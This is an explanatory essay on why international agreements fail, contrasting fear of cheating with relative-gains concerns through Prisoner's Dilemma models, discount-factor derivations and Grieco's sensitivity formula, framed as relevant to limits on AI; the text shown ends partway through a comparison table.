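# Fear of Cheating and Relative-Gains Concerns as Obstacles to International Agreements, with Application to Limits on AI

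## What separates fear of cheating from concern over relative gains?

Governments often fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off. Rivals keep building weapons that neither wants to pay for, and trading partners keep tariffs that cost them both money. Scholars of international relations have offered two main explanations. A government may expect its partner to break the agreement in secret, or to keep the agreement and gain more from it. From the 1980s on, theorists debated which of these does more to prevent cooperation, focusing mostly on trade talks and Cold War arms control. The question also matters for proposals that states limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because better inspection reduces the fear of cheating but may not reassure a government that worries about falling behind.

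Both explanations start from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. The word does not imply disorder. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Unlike a firm that breaks a contract, which can end up in court, a government that breaks a treaty faces only what other governments choose to do about it.

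A government cheats when it joins an agreement and then breaks it, usually in secret. Game theorists call this defection. A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its partner gets. Suppose a trade treaty adds $2 billion a year to one country's income and $3 billion to its partner's. The first country gains $2 billion in absolute terms but loses $1 billion relative to its partner.

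Neorealism, also called structural realism, is the theory that anarchy makes states guard their security and their position relative to others. Its standard statement is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). On this view, each state has to protect itself, and its means of doing so matter only relative to what its neighbours have. According to Open University teaching material, governments that must look after their own security watch how power is distributed across the whole system, so worry about the other side's security position may lead them to give up economic growth or turn down a good trade deal.

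Neoliberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy when institutions make cheating easier to detect and more damaging to the cheater. Grieco (1988), a critic of the theory, acknowledged in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that its adherents agree with neorealists that anarchy impedes cooperation, but they deny that it rules cooperation out. The central text is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), about international regimes, the standing rules and organisations that govern a field such as trade. As Fearon (1998) summarises Keohane's case in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, regimes provide more information about what each government is doing, which exposes breaches and allows reputations to form. Their written rules define what counts as a breach. They also tie many issues together over many years, so a government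 that is caught cheating puts a long run of future dealings at risk. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, described the usual division between the schools as one in which neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about absolute gains, and neorealists that they care largely about relative ones.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the argument relied on one small model. Two sides each choose whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it), and neither can bind the other. The table gives each side's points, with A's first.

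| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both break it and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

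This game models the fear of cheating, and Fearon shows that the temptation to cheat comes from delay. In his version, a breach goes unanswered for some time because the partner has not yet noticed it or cannot yet respond. With the points above, the cheater gets 5 a round during that delay, and then both sides drop to 1. Without the delay, the cheater would go straight from 3 to 1, so no government would have a reason to cheat.

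To illustrate concern over relative gains, the table's joint-cooperation outcome can be changed to 3 for A and 4 for B. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, since B still prefers 5 to 4. Compared with joint defection, A gains 2 and B gains 3. If A's government counts only its own points, it signs as long as it trusts B to comply. If it also counts the gap, it has reason for concern even when B complies fully, because B moves a point further ahead every round. A government that counted only the gap would see no value even in the original deal, because 3 against 3 and 1 against 1 both leave it level with its rival.

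The game alone does not show whether governments count absolute or relative gains. Miller criticizes both schools on this point in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. The model adds up the long-run benefits of cooperation, which suits the institutionalists, but it gives them no grounds for dismissing the worry that a partner will later exploit its larger share of the gains. Miller adds that neorealists are unclear about why this exploitation must happen or what it would look like.

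### Two questions that tell the obstacles apart

Two hypothetical offers do better than the bare game at separating the obstacles.

- **The detection question:** would the state sign if it could see every breach and answer it at once?
- **The balance question:** would it sign if compliance left the balance of power unchanged, but nobody could check compliance?

Under the detection question, cheating is no longer a danger, but the agreement's terms stay the same. The state is still vulnerable to cheating by its partner under the balance question, which removes only the shift in power.

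A hypothetical arms limit shows how the answers combine. States A and B each have 400 long-range missiles and plan to build 200 more. A draft treaty freezes both at 400, with no inspections. A's government worries that B could build extra missiles in a hidden factory. It also worries that if both sides honour the freeze, B will spend what it saves on more divisions. B already has the larger army, and A had been counting on its new missiles to offset that advantage. A's government values an end to the missile race at 10, before subtracting the loss it expects from each worry. In every row of the table, the two losses add up to more than 10, so A rejects the draft as it stands.

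| Loss A expects from cheating | Loss A expects from B's larger gain | Detection question | Balance question | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Yes (10 − 3 = 7) | No (10 − 12 = −2) | Fear of cheating |
| 3 | 12 | No (10 − 12 = −2) | Yes (10 − 3 = 7) | Relative gains |
| 6 | 6 | Yes (10 − 6 = 4) | Yes (10 − 6 = 4) | The two worries together |
| 12 | 12 | No (10 − 12 = −2) | No (10 − 12 = −2) | Each worry by itself |

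If A expects to lose 12 from B's cheating and only 3 from the advantage the agreement gives B, then inspections and a readiness to respond to violations are enough to get A to join. Allowing A extra missiles to offset B's new divisions would not help, because A would still not believe that B was keeping to its own limit. If the figures are reversed, the extra missiles would get A to join, but inspections would not. A would refuse even if it could watch every factory in B around the clock, because it fears the advantage B would gain while complying.

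The case where A expects to lose 6 from cheating and 6 from unequal gains is easy to overlook. A would sign if it had only one of these worries, but it refuses because it has both. Neither can then be singled out as the cause, and negotiators can offer whichever remedy is easier to provide. If A expects to lose 12 on each count, it will sign only if it gets both inspections backed by a ready response to cheating and a rebalanced treaty.

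In practice, the two worries are not independent. Fearon points out that retaliation can lose its force when an agreement has already shifted bargaining power, so if A has fallen behind B under the freeze, A is also less able to respond to a breach. A relative loss can therefore make cheating more dangerous. The detection question also treats detecting a breach and responding to it as one problem, but a government that detects a breach may still have no good response.

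### Refusals that have neither cause

Suppose A answers no to both questions and is then offered full inspection, an immediate response to any breach, and a treaty that leaves the balance where it was. The government that expected to lose 12 on each count would accept, because it would now keep its full gain of 10. If A still refuses, it has some reason other than fear of cheating or concern over relative gains.

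An agreement may offer no joint gain. A's leaders may think they are winning the missile race and prefer to continue it. A would then rate joint defection at 3 and joint cooperation at 1, a ranking that game theorists call Deadlock. Inspections would not help, because A does not want the joint cooperation they would protect. Oye, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, advised scholars who see conflict to suspect Deadlock before asking why states failed to realise a common interest. Fearon accepts that Deadlock explains some cases but thinks scholars have also turned to it too quickly. Governments that reject an offer in the hope of a better one can seem to want no agreement, even while the delay harms them considerably.

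That kind of holding out is part of the bargaining problem, in which parties disagree over which of several mutually beneficial agreements to adopt. A wants the freeze to cover bombers as well as missiles, and B wants it to cover only missiles, but both would prefer either version to no treaty. Fearon treats this as a third obstacle, distinct from cheating and from relative gains.

People easily confuse a government's disappointment at getting less than it wanted with a concern over relative gains, because in both cases the government complains that the other side is getting too much. Miller describes the 1993 border agreement between China and India as a relative loss for India, which accepted the existing line and so got less than it wanted. That compares what India got with what it wanted. A relative-gains objection, as defined above, would have been that China gained more from the settlement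 than India did and could later use the difference against India.

### Why public statements rarely settle the matter

Governments seldom answer hypothetical questions in public, and what they say about actual offers is weak evidence of their reasons. Complaining about verification (collecting evidence on whether parties comply, and judging whether they do) is respectable, because it makes a government look willing and the other side look untrustworthy. A government that dislikes the terms, or wants no treaty at all, can make the same complaint. Fearon finds this in the American debate over SALT I, the first round of the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to agreements in 1972. He writes that military objections to the monitoring were often "just acceptable cover for not liking the terms of the deal", as they had been in the 1950s.

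An offer of inspection can likewise make a government seem worried about cheating when it has another motive. At the Geneva summit of 1955, the United States proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. Fearon, relying on McGeorge Bundy's history of nuclear policy, writes that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported the proposal as a way to divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well.

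Complaints about the other side's advantage are no easier to interpret. Grieco and the political scientist Michael Mastanduno documented the United States, the European Community and Japan bargaining hard for the better share of trade deals, and both took this as support for the relative-gains view. Fearon requires stronger evidence, namely that leaders feared a particular disadvantage would later lead to military danger or economic extortion by the partner, and he judges the evidence for that in their cases slim. A minister who protests that a deal favours the foreigners may simply want better terms, or may worry about the long-run health of the country's own high-technology firms, which is a concern with absolute gains.

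When governments expect that no deal could be enforced, they have little reason to negotiate seriously. Some refusals therefore produce hardly any statements, and the talks that do happen over-represent disputes about terms. Private papers are better evidence of a government's reasons than speeches. Its behavior after it wins a concession also helps to reveal them. If it demanded inspections, obtained them and promptly found a new objection, cheating was probably not its main worry.

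### The debate from 1979 to 1993

Waltz's 1979 book set out the neorealist position that later authors attacked or defended. The institutionalist reply took shape in 1984 with Keohane's *After Hegemony* and Lipson's "International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs". Lipson argued that cooperation is harder to sustain in security than in trade because betrayal in security matters can do much more damage. In 1985 *World Politics* devoted an issue to cooperation under anarchy. Oye wrote the introduction, and Robert Axelrod and Keohane contributed "Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy".

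Until 1988, institutionalists focused on cheating as the obstacle to overcome. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, published that year, argued that the institutionalists Axelrod, Keohane, Lipson and Arthur Stein had misread the realist analysis of anarchy, because states also fear that a partner that complies will gain more than they do.

Two formal replies followed in the *American Political Science Review* in 1991. In September, Snidal (1991) argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among more than two competitors. Powell's article appeared in December. David Baldwin's *Neorealism and Neoliberalism* (1993) then collected nine of the main articles, including those by Lipson, Axelrod and Keohane, Grieco, Snidal and Powell, along with an essay in which Keohane addressed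 the realist challenge after the Cold War. Powell (1994) reviewed the book at length in *Anarchy in international relations theory*. Miller reads Powell as arguing that both schools had mistaken an effect for a cause: how much a state minds its partner's gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, and a theory should explain that concern instead of assuming an answer, as each school had.

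## Why is cheating thought to be worse in security than in trade?

Governments have built far more extensive rules for trade than for weapons. In *International cooperation in economic and security affairs*, Lipson argues that it is misleading to explain this difference by stressing anarchy alone, because the world economy combines anarchy with extensive cooperation. He looks for the explanation in the kinds of strategic interaction typical of each field, starting from research on how repeated dealings can keep even selfish partners from cheating.

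### How repeated play can deter a cheat

Two self-interested governments that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once will both defect. In *The evolution of cooperation*, first published in 1984, Axelrod (2006) studied what changes when the same players meet repeatedly. He ran computer tournaments in which programs played the game against one another. The most successful program was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It never cheats first, retaliates in the next round if its opponent cheats, and resumes cooperating once its opponent does. Lipson noted that much depends on how quickly players retaliate.

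Reciprocity works only if players give enough weight to later rounds. Theorists call this weight the shadow of the future and write it as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point ten rounds away is worth about 0.35. With δ at 0, only the present round counts, as in a game played once. A government may have a low δ because it expects to lose office soon or doubts that the relationship will last.

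A short derivation shows how patient a government must be before honesty pays. Let T be its payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for joint cooperation and P the payoff for joint defection. In the points used earlier, these are 5, 3 and 1. Suppose that a cheat enjoys T for n rounds before its partner catches it, and that the partner then defects for good. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T for the first n rounds and P in every round after that, which adds up to

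T(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that compliance pays at least as well when R ≥ T − δⁿ(T − P), or

**δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The top of the fraction is what the cheater gains in each round before its partner catches it. The bottom is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the punishment begins. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, so δⁿ must be at least 0.5. The table gives the lowest δ that deters cheating, first for those payoffs and then with the payoff for cheating raised to 20.

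| Rounds before punishment (n) | Lowest δ if T = 5 | Lowest δ if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

If a government's δ is 0.9 and the prize is 5, the threat of punishment deters it from cheating even when its partner needs six rounds to notice. If the prize is 20, the threat deters it only when the partner notices after one round.

The same method applies when inspectors have some chance of finding a violation in each round and no fixed deadline, as is the case in practice. With δ at 0.9 and a prize of 5, an 11% chance of detection in each round is enough to deter cheating. With a prize of 20, the chance has to be about 94%. Monitoring that deters cheating for a small prize can therefore fail to deter it for a large one.

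These figures assume a very harsh punishment, and a milder one works only if governments are more patient. Against tit for tat, a government can cheat once, accept 0 points in a single round of retaliation, and then return to cooperation. With the original payoffs, δ must be at least two-thirds to deter this, compared with 0.5 when permanent punishment begins after one round. But permanent punishment also hurts the victim, which gets 1 point a round when it could have had 3.

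### What institutions add

Axelrod and Keohane's 1985 essay listed four things that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes from round to round, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when their conduct changes. In the condition above, long horizons raise δ, regular stakes rule out the round in which T jumps from 5 to 20, and good information and quick feedback reduce n.

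In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) explained how institutions can improve several of these at once without any enforcement power. He drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who had shown that private parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law establishes who is liable for what, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, but Keohane argued that regimes bring governments somewhat closer to all three.

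His treatment of information draws on another economist, George Akerlof, who wrote about the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only a middling price, so owners of sound cars stop selling. Similarly, a reliable government may find no partner for a deal it would have honoured if others cannot tell it from a cheat. A regime helps it prove its reliability through records, regular meetings and contacts among officials, and so makes possible agreements that suspicion alone would have blocked.

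Once governments have set up a forum and agreed on its rules, further agreements take less bargaining to reach, and replacing the whole structure would be difficult. Keohane used this to explain why regimes can outlive the dominant power that helped create them. It also lengthens the shadow of the future, because a government that wrecks a working regime cannot easily build another.

Regimes may tie issues together less firmly than Keohane expected. Lipson observed that separate bureaucracies usually control a state's participation in separate regimes. A trade ministry has strong reasons to protect its long-running trade dealings, but it has little say over the defence ministry. That division strengthens ties within an issue over time and weakens ties between issues, so a government caught breaking an arms limit may suffer no harm to its trade relations.

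In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) made a broader objection. As a realist, he held that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and the calculations of the strongest states, and have little independent effect on what states do. States still have to choose to obey the rules they wrote. Keohane could agree with that last point, since his regimes work by changing states' incentives to obey. The two disagree about how much those incentives matter when a government believes its security is at stake. *After Hegemony* is a study of the world economy, so it is unlikely to include the hardest cases.

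### Lipson's two differences

Lipson accepted that repeated play can sustain cooperation in trade or security, but argued that security makes this harder for two reasons. A state that cooperates while its partner defects can suffer immediate and potentially grave losses, and the risk of inadequate monitoring is greater.

The second difference, poor monitoring, enters the derivation as a larger n or a smaller chance of detection in each round. Lipson called the difficulty of monitoring compliance a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation. His example was SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, whose opponents complained that the United States could not properly check compliance. He traced the difficulty to the features of particular weapons, the wording of the treaty's provisions, and the limits of remote surveillance without on-site inspections. Such complaints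 can also be a cover for other objections, as they often were over SALT I.

Cheating is easier to detect in trade because an exporter whose goods face a new tariff finds out at the border and has every reason to complain to its own government. Other barriers, such as technical standards or purchasing rules that quietly favour domestic firms, are harder to detect. The Tokyo Round of trade negotiations in the 1970s made these barriers more visible to foreign producers, which Lipson regarded as a major accomplishment. So trade has monitoring problems too, and governments have reduced some of them by agreement.

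Poor monitoring can also make an honest partner look like a cheat. Lipson quoted the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that a state facing a possible enemy wants "to be as confident as the true state of affairs justifies". With δ at 0.9, permanent cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30. If a false alarm sets off permanent punishment in 5% of rounds, the same agreement is worth only about 24, although nobody has cheated. A government that lowers its standard of proof to catch cheats sooner will lose some of the agreement's value to false alarms.

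The deterrence condition does not include Lipson's first difference, the grave loss to the state that cooperates alone. It contains the cheat's payoffs T, R and P but not the victim's payoff S, because a self-interested cheat does not care how much the victim suffers. The size of the victim's loss matters earlier, when a government decides whether to risk that loss by joining an agreement.

Still, under an arms limit, the victim's loss of security is often the cheat's gain in leverage, so a very low S tends to come with a very high T. A severe enough betrayal can also prevent the victim from punishing it. Axelrod and Keohane pointed out that neither side in an economic relationship can usually eliminate the other or transform the game in a single move, whereas a successful surprise attack may do both. They concluded that military and economic issues differ more in the shadow of the future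 than in their payoffs.

A change to the model shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a secret build-up gives the cheat such a large lead that it gets 4 points a round even after discovery, instead of the 1 it got in the earlier version. It now gets 5 a round while hidden and 4 afterwards, compared with 3 for complying, so no value of δ can deter it. A secret or sudden advance aimed at a decisive lead is called a breakout. Repeated play can deter cheating only if the victim is still able to retaliate after finding out.

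### Jervis on vulnerability

Lipson credited his point about grave losses to earlier work on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so its neighbours could feel threatened even if Britain intended no harm.

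Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He used the Stag Hunt, a game based on Rousseau's story of a group of hunters. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit alone, but the stag escapes if anyone leaves his post. Nobody gains by betraying the others, so the game is much more favorable to cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day may chase the rabbit, even if he likes venison and largely trusts his companions. The risk of a grave enough loss can thus prevent cooperation among parties who have no wish to cheat.

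A state that can survive being cheated need not decide in advance whether to trust its partner. It can cooperate first, watch what the partner does, and respond. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was politically stable and protected by the Channel, so it could let small disturbances on the Continent pass and still stop an aggressor once his intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had revealed himself. It therefore wanted tight control over European disputes and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

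The American debate about building the hydrogen bomb involved the same disagreement over vulnerability. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Both camps had the same evidence about Soviet honesty, but they disagreed about how bad it would be to fall behind.

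A state's vulnerability depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis combined this with whether governments can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and obtained four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments cannot tell the forces apart** | The most dangerous world: arming for protection threatens others, and waiting is risky | Arms still alarm neighbours, but all can be reasonably secure at once |
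| **Governments can tell the forces apart** | Attack remains tempting, but an aggressor's preparations give warning | The safest world: peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

The first variable mainly affects S. Where defence has the advantage, a state that discovers a violation can usually hold its ground while it rearms. The second affects monitoring, since inspectors learn less from counting weapons if the same weapon could serve for attack or defence. Lipson saw this problem in the then-current dispute over the MX, a new American land-based missile. The Reagan administration presented it as a way to catch up with Soviet forces and deter an attack, while critics saw it as a weapon that could strike first.

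Geography and technology shape both variables, and policy can too, to some extent. Jervis reports that some American analysts around 1960 thought both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. If its missiles could survive a first strike, the Soviet government would have less reason to fear American cheating and less reason to launch them early in a crisis. The United States would, however, lose some of its ability to coerce.

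### How much distrust a state can afford

A worked example quantifies the first of Lipson's differences. A government with δ = 0.9 is deciding whether to join an agreement, and it thinks there is a probability q that its partner will cheat from the start. If it stays out, both sides defect in every round and it gets 1 point each time, for a total of 10. If it joins and the partner complies, it gets 3 points a round, for a total of 30. If it joins and the partner cheats, it gets S in the first round, notices the cheating, and gets 1 in every later round, for a total of S + 9.

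Joining is worthwhile if (1 − q) × 30 + q × (S + 9) is at least 10, which simplifies to q ≤ 20/(21 − S). The government can accept a 95% chance that its partner will cheat if being cheated once gives a payoff of S = 0, but only about a 17% chance if S = −100. The next table adds a middle case and shows what happens if the government takes four rounds to notice the cheating and suffers the same loss in each.

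| Payoff in each round of being cheated (S) | Highest acceptable risk if it notices after 1 round | Highest acceptable risk if it notices after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% |
| −10 | 65% | 35% |
| −100 | 17% | 5% |

In the top row, the government hardly needs to trust its partner. It can sign, find out whether the partner cheats, and leave with little loss if it does. A country that lowers a tariff is in roughly this position, because it can raise the tariff again. In the bottom row, one round of betrayal loses the government five times the 20 points it could hope to gain from the agreement, so it must be at least 83% sure of its partner before it signs, and 95% sure if it is slow to detect a breach.

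The table also shows that each of Lipson's two differences matters more when the other is present. Slow detection lowers the acceptable risk by ten percentage points when a breach does little harm, but cuts it by more than two-thirds when the harm is grave. A state can accept some danger if its monitoring is excellent, or poor monitoring if a breach would barely hurt it, but few governments would sign an agreement with both problems.

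The numbers are only illustrative, and −100 may understate the loss. A government that thinks a breach could end its existence might refuse to put any finite figure on it, in which case almost no level of trust would be high enough. Leaders looking at the same forces can also disagree about S. Jervis noted that France after the First World War was willing to give up more than Britain was for extra security, and saw Germany as more of a threat. In the example's terms, France had both a lower S and a higher q.

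A state has two obvious ways to improve its position without knowing its partner any better. One is to reduce what it would lose if the partner cheated. Jervis discusses a 1970s proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) fair payment for their property if they left. Many were willing to stay if the others stayed, but each feared being among the last to sell in a rush. Jervis expected the guarantee to persuade more of them to stay because it would have made leaving easier.

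The other is to divide a large exchange into small ones. If a deal would expose a state to a loss of 100, carrying it out in ten equal stages with a check after each means the state risks only 10 before each check. The partner also has less to gain from any one breach and more future cooperation to lose. Jervis thought that conflict among peaceful states would be much more common if international politics did not usually proceed in such small steps. This approach suits trade, where governments can lower tariffs by a few points a year, but it does not suit some military steps. A country cannot usefully give up a tenth of its only advantage in a surprise attack, or dismantle its last few warheads as safely as its first few hundred.

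### How far the argument goes

Lipson did not claim that security cooperation is impossible, and the model does not imply it. The thresholds depend on the payoffs, the delay and the discount factor, which vary within each field. Lipson himself named an economic exception, the American decision of August 15, 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold. Foreign governments that held dollars had no chance to respond before it took effect.

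There are also military exceptions. Axelrod devoted a chapter to the First World War, when enemy units on quiet stretches of the Western Front avoided killing each other for long periods. The same soldiers faced each other for weeks, each side noticed a breach immediately and could answer it, and no single shot would decide the war, so n was small, T was modest and the future mattered. The truces broke down when commanders ordered raids, which took the decision away from the men who had been reciprocating. The example supports the mechanism but counts against any simple division between economic and military affairs.

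A looser version of Lipson's claim is consistent with these cases. Damaging and hard-to-detect betrayals are more common in security than in trade, so cooperation on security should be rarer, but an arms agreement should be feasible when a violation would be slow to do harm and easy to see. The most visible evidence for this claim is that security agreements are scarcer than trade agreements, but other explanations fit that fact about equally well.

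Grieco expects the same scarcity from relative gains. His model includes a sensitivity coefficient for how much a state minds its partner's larger gain, and the coefficient is higher when the partner could turn that gain into a military threat. Security agreements would then be rare even if every government could monitor every other perfectly. Another possible explanation is that trade agreements create more value than arms limits do, which would make R higher in trade and cooperation easier to sustain. Raising R from 3 to 4 in the original game, for example, lowers the δ needed for prompt deterrence from 0.5 to 0.25. Trade would then produce more agreements even if states feared cheating no more in security than in trade.

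Comparisons among security agreements can better separate these explanations. An arms limit may be easy to monitor and slow to exploit, yet leave one side clearly ahead. If states usually sign such limits, Lipson's argument gains support, and if they usually refuse them, Grieco's does. When the terms are balanced but monitoring is poor, signing supports Grieco's argument and refusal supports Lipson's. Pure cases of either kind are hard to find.

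The two fears are also difficult to separate in theory, since both grow with a state's vulnerability. Mearsheimer treats it as a basic fact of international politics that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, which may be good today and bad tomorrow. Jervis similarly argued that inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of danger, but that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that an honest partner will not later develop aggressive intentions and the means to act on them.

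Ten years before Grieco's article, Jervis had also noticed that this uncertainty complicates generosity. He recommended that a state increase its partner's gains from cooperation, even if the partner receives the whole increase, because a partner with more to lose is less likely to cheat. In a footnote he added that the extra benefits must not improve the partner's power so much that it becomes a greater menace later. If they do, the concession makes the partner less likely to cheat but more dangerous.

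## Why does Grieco say verified cooperation can still fail?

Grieco centered his 1988 critique of the institutionalists on the danger that Jervis had mentioned only in a footnote. He accepted that institutions can ease the fear of cheating but argued that a government may refuse an agreement even when it expects its partner to keep every promise.

### From anarchy to refusal

Grieco and the institutionalists disagree about what anarchy means. He quotes Axelrod, Keohane and Lipson to show that they understood it as the lack of anyone to enforce promises, which makes cheating the main danger. Realists, as Grieco presents them, also take anarchy to mean that a state has no guarantee against an attempt to destroy it. A world court that enforced every treaty but could not stop a war would solve the problem of cheating, but states would still lack that guarantee.

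States that fear for their survival worry about relative gains, because a state's capabilities protect it only if they compare well with a possible attacker's. An agreement that makes a state richer can leave it less safe if it strengthens the partner more. If a friendly partner later turns hostile, it will already have the advantage it gained from the agreement.

Grieco called states that reason this way "defensive positionalists". *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes a passage in which he says their fundamental goal in any relationship is to prevent others from improving their relative capabilities. They are defensive because they mainly want to avoid falling behind, and do not necessarily want to get as far ahead as they can. Grieco concluded that a state will decline to join an agreement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining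 more, or are likely to. It will do so even if it gives up large absolute gains.

The institutionalists' assumptions excluded this worry. Stein, for instance, acknowledged that states in his theory look only at their own returns, which he called a liberal rather than a mercantilist view of self-interest. Grieco found it hard to see how Stein could combine that view with his claim to start from the classic picture of states preoccupied with their own preservation.

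Grieco treated cheating and unequal gains as separate problems, and complained that institutionalists focused only on the first. His rule does not depend on compliance, so an agreement that everyone expects to hold can still fail if one side expects to gain less than the other. He did not claim that every such agreement fails, or that cheating is unimportant.

### The sensitivity coefficient

Grieco also expressed the argument as a formula for how much an agreement is worth to a state, which economists call a utility function:

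**U = V − k(W − V)**

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's. The sensitivity coefficient, k, measures how much the state minds each unit by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. The state accepts the agreement if U is above 0 and refuses if U is below 0.

Lieshout works through a case in which the state gains 25 and its partner gains 60, a gap of 35. If k is 0.7, the state subtracts 24.5 from its gain, which leaves U at 0.5, and it accepts. If k is 1, it subtracts the full 35, U falls to −10, and it refuses. The threshold for refusing is a k of 25/35, or about 0.71.

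Rearranging the formula shows that a state will tolerate a gain by its partner of up to V(1 + 1/k). The table applies this limit to a state whose own gain is 25.

| Sensitivity (k) | Largest gain for the partner that the state will accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 30 |

Only the ratio of the two gains matters here, so a larger agreement with the same proportions does no better. With k at 1, doubling the gains to 50 and 120 lowers U from −10 to −20. A state can therefore rationally turn down large absolute gains.

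V and W are what each side gains when both comply. Inspectors who catch every breach would make those gains more certain but would not change V or W. Suppose the state also fears that its partner will cheat, and values being cheated at −100. The table shows the state's expected value from signing the agreement with gains of 25 and 60. It leaves out the fact that a higher k would make being cheated even worse.

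| Chance that the partner cheats | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12.5 | −24.8 | −37 |
| 5% | 18.8 | 2.1 | −14.5 |
| 0% | 25 | 7.5 | −10 |

Better monitoring raises the agreement's value in every column, but it changes the decision only when k is 0 or 0.5, where the state will sign if the risk of cheating is low enough. When k is 1, the state refuses even if cheating is impossible. Concern over relative gains also makes a state more demanding about verification. A state that cares about the gap at k = 0.5 can tolerate only about a 7% risk of cheating, compared with 20% for a state that ignores the gap.

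### What makes a state more sensitive

Grieco expected a state to worry less about a gap in gains that favours an ally in its defence community than about the same gap favouring an antagonist. In his account, k, the state's sensitivity to such gaps, is also higher when the agreement concerns security instead of economic welfare, and when the state's power has been declining. It is higher, too, if the partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities or carry the resulting influence into other fields.

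These conditions help explain why a government might accept an unequal tariff deal with an ally but refuse an equally lopsided arms limit with a rival. In the 1988 article, however, k never falls to zero, even between allies, because today's ally may become an enemy. Lieshout notes that Grieco softened this two years later, writing that k is above zero in virtually all cooperative relationships and allowing an exception for allies who face a clear and immediate threat. Grieco also changed the refusal rule, so that a state refuses when it expects the gap to favour its partners substantially.

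The formula does not provide a way to measure k. If an analyst infers a high k from a government's refusal, and then uses the high k to explain the refusal, the reasoning is circular. A researcher can avoid this by using Grieco's conditions, checking whether a partner is a rival, or whether a state's power is declining, before looking at how the state responded to the agreement.

The formula also fits poorly with the idea of a defensive state, because a gap in the state's own favour adds to U just as a gap against it subtracts. Suppose a state would lose 5 in a trade war and its rival would lose 20. With k at 0.5, U is −5 + 7.5, or 2.5, so the state would choose to harm itself to harm its rival more, which goes well beyond avoiding a fall in position. Grieco wrote that gaps favouring the partner were more important, which suggests using a lower k when the state is ahead, but the formula uses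 the same k for both.

### How relative gains affect the temptation to cheat

The two obstacles can reinforce each other, as applying Grieco's function to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows. A government that cheats alone gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If it also values being ahead, cheating is worth 5 + 5k. Joint cooperation is still worth 3 to each government and joint defection 1, because neither outcome puts one ahead of the other. The incentive to cheat is therefore larger, even though the agreement benefits both equally.

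If cooperation instead gives the government 3 and its partner 4, compliance is worth only 3 − k. The table gives the lowest discount factor δ that deters this government from cheating when permanent punishment begins after one round.

| Sensitivity (k) | Both gain 3 from cooperation | Government gains 3, partner gains 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
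| 2 | 0.86 | None below 1 |

When k is 0, the partner's extra point makes no difference. As k rises, the government must be more patient to keep from cheating, especially when it is falling behind. At k = 2, joint cooperation is worth 1, the same as joint defection, so the government has no reason to protect the agreement. Above 2, it prefers joint defection, which makes the game Deadlock for that government. This can happen even when both governments face a Prisoner's Dilemma in money or missiles, if one of them also counts its position relative to the other.

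### Where the remedies conflict

Some arrangements that discourage cheating also make unequal gains more worrying. Grieco used this to distinguish the theories, comparing their predictions about three features of an agreement.

| Feature | What institutionalists expect | What realists expect |
|---|---|---|
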